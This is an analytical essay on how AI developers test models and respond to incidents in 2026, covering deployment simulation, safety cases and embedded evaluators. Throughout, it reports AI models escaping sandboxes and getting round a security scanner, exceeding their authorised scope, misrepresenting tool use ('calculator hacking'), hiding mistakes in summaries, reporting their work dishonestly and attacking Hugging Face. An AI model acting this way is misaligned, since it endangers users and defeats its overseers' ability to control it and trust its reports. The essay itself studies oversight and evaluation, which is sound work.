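OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. Interpreting that would require knowing how many sessions the model ran and how many gave it a reason to break a rule.

### Does the repair reach the cause?

Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but he thought the company had not fixed the main problem. In his view, the model puts finishing its task above following the restrictions on how to do it, and monitoring catches its attempts to break those restrictions but does not change that priority. He had hoped to read that the model now rarely tried. He warned that a company that keeps patching the latest incident is "sitting on a time bomb", because a more capable model will find ways around the patches.

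Developers should report how often a model attempts forbidden actions as well as how often it succeeds, because two models with the same number of incidents can pose different risks. Suppose one model attempts 100 forbidden actions a week and a monitor stops 95 of them, while another attempts only five and has no monitor. Five actions get through in both cases, but the first model would do far more harm if the monitor broke or the model learned to evade it.

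Mowshowitz also doubted that the model had simply forgotten its instructions. The scanner incident supports him, since the model explained that it was getting round a control. But one incident cannot show how important forgetting was in general, and OpenAI said that training the model to remember helped it behave well for longer. OpenAI could help settle this by repeating the restriction to the model just before it reached the barrier. If the model then stopped, forgetting was probably an important cause, but if it carried on, better memory would not be enough to prevent the problem.

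OpenAI never claimed that its new tests were complete. It argued, as it had after the GPT-4o update, that real use reveals problems that tests miss. This time, however, it had started with limited, monitored use, which worked to the extent that the failures appeared before the public had access. Mowshowitz accepts that this approach can work if each failure leads the developer to the underlying problem. But he complains that OpenAI did not explain why its earlier system caught the misbehaviour only after it had happened, or how the new one would catch behaviour that nobody had anticipated.

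### Passing a test without curing the fault

Suppose a pharmacy chatbot called Galen recommends a dangerous dose because a parent gave a child's weight in pounds and Galen treated the number as kilograms. The engineers write 200 questions with weights in pounds and train Galen until it gets them all right. That perfect score could mean that Galen has learned to check the unit of every number before it works out a dose, which would fix the problem, or that it has learned only to convert a number when it sees the word "pounds".

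To find out which it learned, the engineers need questions that have the same underlying difficulty but look different. Someone who has not seen the training questions could write 200 about medicines measured in teaspoons or weights given in stones. The engineers would then try both sets on Galen before and after the repair. The results might look like this:

| Version of Galen | Wrong answers on pounds | Wrong answers on other units |
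|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 40% | 30% |
| After, if it learned only about pounds | 0% | 28% |
| After, if it learned to check units | 0% | 2% |

The results from before the repair are necessary because a good score on teaspoons afterwards would not show that the repair worked if the old version already handled them well.

The new questions also stop being a reliable test once the engineers train on them, because Galen might learn about teaspoons and stones and still confuse milligrams with micrograms. So the engineers have to keep holding back fresh questions.

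New variants of the test for OpenAI's model would change both the task and the restriction. The model might face a spending limit, a locked file or an instruction to wait for approval, none of which involves a sandbox. If it respected all of these under pressure to finish, that would be good evidence against Mowshowitz's diagnosis. If it stopped escaping from sandboxes but exceeded the spending limit, OpenAI would have fixed the behavior seen in the incident but not its cause. OpenAI did not report such a comparison.

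### What went wrong next

A later attack provides some evidence about OpenAI's repairs, though it involved other models and a different setting. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had built its new safeguards for employees' use of the long-running model, but this attack happened during testing. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report carried by DT Next, says that two employees had told executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to be done quickly so that the models could be released on time. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company took all security concerns seriously but recognised that it needed to move faster.

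OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, strengthened its sandboxes and began to monitor much more of what its models do with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

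In September, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and consulted a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded from the Hugging Face attack that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. But the long-running model had escaped a sandbox before that attack. OpenAI seems to have first applied the lesson where that escape occurred, and more widely only after a worse failure.

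A narrow test written in response to one failure can also miss a similar one. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September. On 9 July, OpenAI discovered that models in training had put instructions into summaries of their work to hide mistakes from users. On 9 August, it found 27 examples of another model adding unrelated instructions to its summaries. The two problems may have different causes, but a test that checked only for attempts to hide mistakes would have missed the second. A test for any instruction that didn't belong in a summary could have caught both.

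OpenAI's tests did catch one serious problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company shelved the model before release. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. When it exceeded its authorised scope, it sometimes turned to outside tools even if this might be unsafe, much like the long-running model. This would be stronger evidence for tests based on past incidents if OpenAI had said that those tests found the problem.

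### Deployment simulation

An incident-derived test needs an incident. OpenAI has also developed a method that can reveal problems nobody has seen before, which it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

1. They take a random sample of messages that users sent to an earlier model. They remove identifying information, keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
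2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers have not listed.
4. The researchers fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. An AI model then grades the new replies, and the share it marks as bad is the forecast for real use.
5. After the release, they apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecasts.

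Few safety evaluations include the comparison in the last step. If Galen's engineers report three unsafe answers to 1,000 questions they wrote themselves, nobody expects customers to see exactly that rate. But a forecast of 30 unsafe answers per 100,000 real questions can be compared with the actual rate and found wrong.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases in the GPT-5 series. They left out business customers, conversations with attachments and people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. They fixed these forecasts before looking at the real rates, but the method included an update they had made after GPT-5.4 came out. They made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

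The forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7. Some errors were much larger. The largest for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

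Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that simulation can find new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. But the researchers established this only after release, and for a single, fairly common behaviour. So the method could find a problem in one model and badly underestimate it in a later one. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated system and the real one, and estimate that without those differences the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

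### Old failures are poor predictors

OpenAI already used a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. These are close to incident-derived tests, so how well they predicted later problems is relevant to OpenAI's repair of the long-running model. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of prohibited content whose real rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The old prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance, while simulation was right 92% of the time. The old prompts covered nine kinds of content over three releases, which allows at most 27 comparisons, but the difference is large.

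One likely reason is that the old prompts are not typical of what users send. OpenAI chose them because an earlier model had done badly on them. A new model may do better on those prompts and worse on ordinary ones. The old prompts are still useful for checking that an old fault has not returned, but they are a poor guide to the overall harm rate.

Williams and colleagues had predicted that simulation would be more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better on average. Many rates had hardly changed, so assuming no change worked well. Rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5 for 11 kinds, and simulation was closer for eight of those. Developers most need to know about these larger changes before a release.

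Models are also much less likely to recognise simulated conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real conversations (5.4%), but it classified nearly all of the traditional tests as tests.

### What the simulation cannot reach

A conversation is easy to replay because the new model only has to write text. An AI agent that works on code also runs programs, changes files and sends requests over a network. An untested model doing this on live systems could cause the harm that the test was meant to predict.

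Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. They used roughly 120,000 coding trajectories (records of an agent's work) from OpenAI employees' use of GPT-5.4 to simulate GPT-5.5. To check how realistic the imitation was, they showed a third model one real and one simulated trajectory and asked which was real. At first, it mistook the simulated trajectory for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when they gave the imitator the original trajectory, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

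The method works less well when the new model acts very differently from the old one, as OpenAI's long-running model did. Earlier models stopped at the sandbox's limits, so their records could not show what lies beyond them. A simulation might give valuable warning that the new model tries to get out, but it would not necessarily include the unknown weakness that the model actually found after an hour.

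The method can also miss rare harms. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, so developers still need red teaming to look for the worst cases directly.

Testing a new model on old conversations also misses new uses, because those conversations show only what people asked the old model. If the pharmacy chain lets Galen read prescriptions for the first time, no earlier customer will have asked it to explain one. People also bring harder tasks to more capable models. Using the most recent conversations helps with gradual changes in what people ask, but not with a new feature.

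Finally, the simulation of ChatGPT covers one reply at a time. Even when the saved conversation is long, the old model wrote all the earlier replies. If the new model is slightly more flattering, a user might become more confident with each reply and ask for riskier advice, which a single simulated reply would not show. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. That result is reassuring about the average rates they measured, but it is weaker evidence about uncommon harms that build up over weeks.

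Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. When the researchers replaced OpenAI's private data with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An auditor could use such a forecast to spot a large discrepancy in a company's claims, but probably not a small one.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

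Better tests do not help much if a company trains or uses a model before looking at the results. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a leading model. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

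In a safety case, the pharmacy chain might claim that Galen's advice on children's doses is safe enough to offer. It would set out its evidence and the assumptions behind it, for instance that the test questions resemble what parents ask and that a filter catches most doses above the legal maximum. If Galen then harmed a child, investigators could see which assumption had been wrong. The chain would also find it harder to say afterwards that everyone had understood the test to cover only kilograms.

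In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, 卜 describes the main rules in OpenAI's proposal. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto a training run. If nobody answers a priority alert in time, training stops automatically. After a serious incident, researchers run experiments to find the cause, and the company publishes what it learned.

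Some of these rules address failures that OpenAI has had. A required dissent would have given more weight to the testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o in 2025. The search for causes partly addresses Mowshowitz's complaint about patches.

OpenAI's stated reason is that AI development has entered a new era, and it wants to learn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. But it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous for AI will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use,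 and another before release.

Mowshowitz thought that full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of existing practice but still fall short of a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worried about any method that works through a list of known risks. He also wanted OpenAI to treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, and to give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well. The last suggestion is a good one, because executives reportedly put the schedule first when employees raised concerns about monitoring, and three vetoes offer little protection if all three people are under pressure to meet the same deadline.

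### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out what safeguards its models would need as they became more dangerous. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stronger protections against misuse and theft. According to an early version quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind.

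Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Second, governments had been slow to act on AI safety. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels alone, since protecting a model from the most capable state hackers would probably need government help.

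Anthropic decided against keeping the pledge and defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, because it thought this would be contrary to the spirit of the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but it says they are not hard commitments. It will issue a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. Its models at the time did not yet require that review, though Anthropic was running trials of it.

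Unclear tests are a weak reason to drop the pledge. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards anyway, and it could have kept doing so. Uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments, but that is a different problem. The impossibility of the highest safeguards is a better reason, because a company that promises to pause until it achieves them might have to stop for good while its competitors carry on. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

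Critics answer that a pledge to pause is valuable only if the company keeps it when competitors do not. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless. Anthropic says it always planned the policy as a living document. But a commitment that a company can revise just before it becomes hard to keep gives outsiders little protection, even if the revision is honest and well argued.

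### How to tell a stricter standard from a looser one

A revised standard often becomes stricter in one respect and looser in another. The pharmacy chain originally allowed Galen five unsafe answers in 1,000. Suppose that under a new rule, the engineers ask 5,000 questions, include children's doses and publish every unsafe answer, but a committee decides whether to launch instead of a fixed limit. The testing is clearly better, but the committee could approve a version that gives 40 unsafe answers, or eight per 1,000, which the old limit would have stopped.

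Applying the old and new rules to the same results, preferably real ones from the past, shows which decisions change. Anthropic's old policy required a pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, while Version 3.0 requires the company to describe the gap publicly. The new policy is therefore stricter about disclosure but looser about pausing. OpenAI's safety cases are stricter as written, because they give three people the power to stop a run and add a required document. Outsiders could judge the effect better if OpenAI published how many runs the reviewers had delayed or refused.

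A more accurate test makes a standard stricter only if someone has decided what result would block a release. OpenAI's simulation indicated that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more often than GPT-5.4 in most of the categories it measured for coding agents, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The release may have been reasonable if the behaviour was still rare or harmless, but the forecast alone did not commit the company to any action. Results are also harder to compare when developers change how they describe them, as Anthropic did when it began to report jailbreaks by severity.

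Companies sometimes act more cautiously than their rules require. In late 2026, after it had dropped the pledge, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. It said the decision had nothing to do with any security incident. OpenAI paused training more than once. These pauses are evidence of caution, but they don't commit either company to pausing again.

Loosening a rule can also be right, for instance when a filter blocks thousands of harmless requests for every dangerous one. A developer who loosens a rule should say so and give evidence that the old limit was stricter than necessary. Anthropic was open about the change, but its evidence was mostly that the old rule had become too hard to follow rather than unnecessary.

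Outsiders also need to be able to check whether a company has reached a limit. At the end of 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the main measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next words of a text, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Nobody else can verify OpenAI's published figures because the company calculated them with internal code. It also did not specify who would enforce the limits.

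## When should failures count against the whole testing method?

A developer can usually explain one missed problem, and repairing the test may be the right response. If problems keep getting past the tests, people have to ask whether the general method of testing works. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much each failure should count against the method.

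### How far two failures should lower confidence

Suppose, using invented percentages, that a regulator is 90% confident that a developer's testing method is valid. If the method is valid, there is a 5% chance in any year that a serious problem gets past the tests and turns up in use. If it is invalid, the chance is 50%.

If the odds that a testing method is valid start at 9 to 1 (90% confidence), and a serious failure is ten times as likely with an invalid method as with a valid one, then one such failure cuts the odds to 0.9 to 1, or about 47% confidence. A second, independent failure cuts them to 0.09 to 1, or about 8%.

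Clean years restore confidence much more slowly than a serious miss lowers it. Even with an invalid method, half of all years pass without a serious miss, so a clean year is only 1.9 times as likely with a valid method as with an invalid one. It would take four clean years to bring the regulator's confidence from 47% back above 90%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a good method misses something serious in only 5% of years. If hundreds of millions of people use a system, that figure might be 30%, and one failure would then lower the regulator's confidence only from 90% to 84%. Raw incident counts also depend on how much people use AI. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) cite Stanford figures showing that documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, and they see a widening gap between how fast AI is deployed and how well its safety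 can be checked. But people also used AI more, so the count could have risen even if the tests were as good as before. A developer that thinks 5% is too low should state its own figure before the next failure.

The second failure also has to be independent of the first. If two AI agents escape through the same hole in a sandbox, the second escape was likely whether or not the method is valid. If its chance was 60% with a valid method and 80% with an invalid one, for example, it would lower confidence in the method from 47% to about 40%, not to 8% as an independent failure would. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Even if he is right, the incidents are not 80 independent pieces of evidence, because many may come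 from the same tendency of agents to keep going when something blocks them. Any that happened after OpenAI knew about that tendency would still count against its repairs.

### What an excuse does to the calculation

Suppose the developer blames the first failure on a contractor who used the wrong settings. If the regulator is certain this is true, and contractors are as likely to make this mistake with a valid method as with an invalid one, the failure is not evidence for or against the method. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the regulator's confidence stays at 90%. If the regulator is only partly convinced, its new confidence is a weighted average of 90% and 47%.

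| How sure the regulator is of the excuse | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in the method after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 47% |
| 50% | 4.1 | 69% |
| 90% | 1.5 | 86% |
| 100% | 1 | 90% |

A regulator who fully accepts every excuse learns nothing from failures and may draw the wrong conclusion from other evidence. Suppose serious failures occur in five of the next ten years, as one would expect if the testing method were invalid. If the regulator excuses all the failures but counts the five clean years in the method's favour, its confidence that the method is valid rises from 90% to 99.6%. Counting the failures as well would lower that confidence from 90% to 0.2%.

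Each of the five excuses might have seemed reasonable by itself. One way the regulator can guard against this is to apply every excuse to passing results as well. If contractors often use the wrong settings, some passing results probably came from badly run tests, and the regulator should give passing results less weight.

### Which method is at fault?

A failure can count against one test or against every test of the same kind. It counts against every test of that kind if even the best possible one, run competently, would have missed the problem.

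Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses this sort of argument. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face much earlier in development, so no test of a final version could have prevented the attack. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the kind of evaluation it recommends. But anyone can check the argument about timing.

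By contrast, a better test of the same general kind might well have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. This failure therefore counts more against OpenAI's choice of tests than against testing models before release.

### Lakatos's criterion

Nobody has the numbers needed for the Bayesian calculation, but the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a criterion that doesn't require them. He thought scientists were entitled to protect a central theory by changing the assumptions around it, but only if the changes did more than account for the latest failure. He called a revision progressive if it predicted something new that observations then confirmed, and degenerating if it only accommodated what people already knew.

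In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. In 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever confirmed a sighting, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Both of Le Verrier's explanations were reasonable when he proposed them, and astronomers could tell which was right only by looking for the planets.

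When the pharmacy chain adds weights in pounds to Galen's test after a dosing error, it accounts for that error but predicts nothing new. It would make a new prediction if it announced that the repaired Galen would give fewer than one dangerous dose per 10,000 real questions about children over the next six months. If pharmacists then checked a large enough sample and found ten times that rate, the chain could hardly say that the revised test worked.

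The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos set no time limit for giving up a failing theory. Such a theory sometimes recovers, so its defenders can always ask for a few more years. Lakatos accepted that people may rationally stick with it as long as they admit its poor record. Astronomers can work that way, but a regulator has to decide in the meantime whether the public may use a product. The regulator can set a time limit by agreeing with the developer on a prediction and a date.

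### Diesel cars that passed in the laboratory

For years, regulators tested cars' exhaust in laboratories by running each car through a fixed series of speeds on rollers. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable emissions sensors and drove them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides than American rules allowed, in one case up to 35 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone did not explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

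In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted installing software that recognised the laboratory test and reduced emissions during it. The head of its American business told Congress that, as he understood it, a couple of software engineers were responsible.

Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests, but the testing method was also at fault, because a car could pass a fixed, predictable test without being clean in ordinary use. The British government tested 37 diesel models and reported in 2016 that it had found no other company using software like Volkswagen's. Yet the cars' average emissions on the road were about six times the laboratory limit. Their makers had designed them to do well under the narrow conditions of the test, and some cars cleaned their exhaust less thoroughly in cool weather.

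In 2011, the European Commission's own research centre had published road measurements showing the same problem, and officials had started preparing a road test before the scandal. From September 2017, new models also had to pass a test on public roads, where they could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. This was a progressive revision because it implied that newly approved diesels would be cleaner when other people measured them, and later roadside measurements did find much lower emissions.

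Regulators who lose confidence in a testing method can keep using it but stop relying on it alone. The EU, for example, kept a laboratory test for cars, which is still useful for comparing them under identical conditions.

### Why people can trust airliners

Regulators formally approve airliners using the same kind of calculation that failed to predict the Fukushima accident. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) asks why it seems to work for aircraft. The American regulator requires each safety-critical system to run for an average of a billion hours between failures. Testing one system for that long would take over 114,000 years, so engineers test the parts and combine the results. To see whether an engine can survive bird strikes, they fire dead birds into it from a cannon, but they still argue about which birds to use, how many and how fast. Yet service records show that most modern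 airliners are about as reliable as calculated.

Downer argues that regulators do not really rely on the tests. They look at how earlier aircraft performed, satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and assume that the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the old ones. This works because airliners fly so often, their designs change slowly, and investigators study each failure closely. In the early 1950s, the Comet's rectangular windows caused stress fractures at the corners, which pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows since. Manufacturers also put electronic flight controls and composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

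Concorde was a much more radical design. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, compared with about 232 million by Boeing 737s. One crashed in 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners, and that regulators should have refused to approve it. A single crash is weak evidence for that figure, since the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere between one crash in 9,000 flights and one in 2 million. But such a wide range supports his broader argument, because it means 27 years of service weren't enough to establish how safe Concorde was.

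Relying on earlier aircraft is risky when a change matters more than it seems to. In 2018 and 2019, after Downer's paper appeared, two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. New flight-control software had pushed the planes' noses down in response to faulty sensor readings. Regulators had approved the aircraft as an update of a design that had been flying for half a century.

AI companies have plenty of experience with models in public use, but they change those models often. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and OpenAI replaces or retrains the model behind it every few months. A safe year with one model is good evidence about the next only if the two behave alike. Regulators make a similar assumption about airliners. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the new model would behave like its predecessor worked about as well on average as OpenAI's simulation. The same assumption would have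 failed badly for the long-running model that escaped its sandbox.

### Can any test result stop a release?

These examples suggest four warning signs that a testing method no longer provides much evidence: no result could block a release, outsiders find the failures, nobody checks the forecasts, and the tester profits from a pass.

If a company releases its models whatever the tests show, its releases give the public no evidence of safety. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch in October 2026 is good evidence that its tests can stop a release. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before it finished. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting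 its work, as quoted in Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update because users liked it, despite its testers' doubts.

One blocked release shows that a bad result can stop a launch, but not how bad the result has to be. Jain's quoted remarks include neither a score nor a threshold. OpenAI also made the decision while the public was paying close attention to its agents' break-ins, and it might be less strict when there is less public attention.

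The next version will be harder to judge. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI will look for the root cause, keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. As with Galen's questions about pounds, passing the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed would mean little unless the retrained model also respected kinds of limits that its training did not cover.

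### Who finds the failures?

A developer has the model, the logs and the training data, so its own staff should find most serious problems first. Because there are so many outsiders, they will always find some too. The testing method should be judged by how many of the outsiders' discoveries the developer already knew about.

Developers can estimate how many problems their testing missed in the same way that biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose a developer has found 18 serious problems and an independent team finds ten. If nine of the ten are already on the developer's list, there are probably about 20 problems in all (18 × 10 / 9). If only two are on the list, there are probably about 90, and the developer has missed most of them. The estimate will be too low if both teams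 look in the same obvious places.

Outsiders found some of the known AI failures, and developers found others. Users complained about GPT-4o's flattery, and Amazon's researchers found the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, but OpenAI caught the long-running model's misbehaviour during a limited trial. OpenAI says it did not work out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Engadget also lists incidents that OpenAI has disclosed, including more than 50 cases in which agents posted ChatGPT users' images on photo-sharing sites. OpenAI deserves credit for finding these cases, but the images were already online by then.

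### Does anyone check the forecasts?

Lakatos's criterion requires predictions that can turn out to be wrong. OpenAI's deployment simulation produces such predictions, and the company published their errors. A statement that a model is "safe enough for release" is such a prediction only if the developer says what would count against it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo is now examining four such claims at OpenAI. One is that models have not attempted subversion (secretly working against their developers) during internal use. A single clear attempt in the logs would refute it. Another claim, that training did not encourage subversion, is harder to refute because a developer could blame almost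 any bad behaviour on something other than training.

### Does the tester profit from a pass?

Williams and Scurrell argue that commercial pressure leads developers to design evaluations to confirm that a model is ready rather than to find as many failures as possible. They point out that aviation, medicine and financial auditing all require outside checks. But outside testers can also have an interest in passing a product. Before the diesel scandal, European carmakers chose and paid the laboratories that tested their cars for approval.

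Suppose an independent tester passes 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. An unsafe model is then 0.32 times as likely to pass as a safe one (the likelihood ratio), so a pass is fairly good evidence of safety. If fear of losing the contract makes the tester pass 99% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones, the ratio rises to 0.81 and a pass is very little evidence of safety. This could happen without the tester lying, if it stopped looking for problems sooner.

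Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside tester that works inside the company. Anthropic is paying for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not meet that standard, so outsiders have less reason to trust a favourable verdict from it, even if its work is honest.

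### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot of outside assessment, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

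Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The METR team at Anthropic and the Apollo team at OpenAI work under quite different terms, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz.

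| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not approved in advance |
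| Publication | Anthropic cannot block it, but can remove narrow categories such as customer data | OpenAI can remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

A further restriction is that Apollo can publish what it hears from OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This protection is useful, but readers would still not know what the employee had said.

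METR has already used its access to Anthropic to disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's favourable findings are more believable because it also publishes unwelcome ones.

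The terms of a review can vary considerably. For the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers had to trust that a possible veto had not made the reviewers more cautious.

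OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but also say plainly that it doesn't meet the promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

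Some of the planned work is still what is needed when a testing method is in doubt. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for misbehaviour, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own evaluations capture deception and manipulation. If the two organisations publish how many of their findings OpenAI already knew about, outsiders could estimate how many problems remain.

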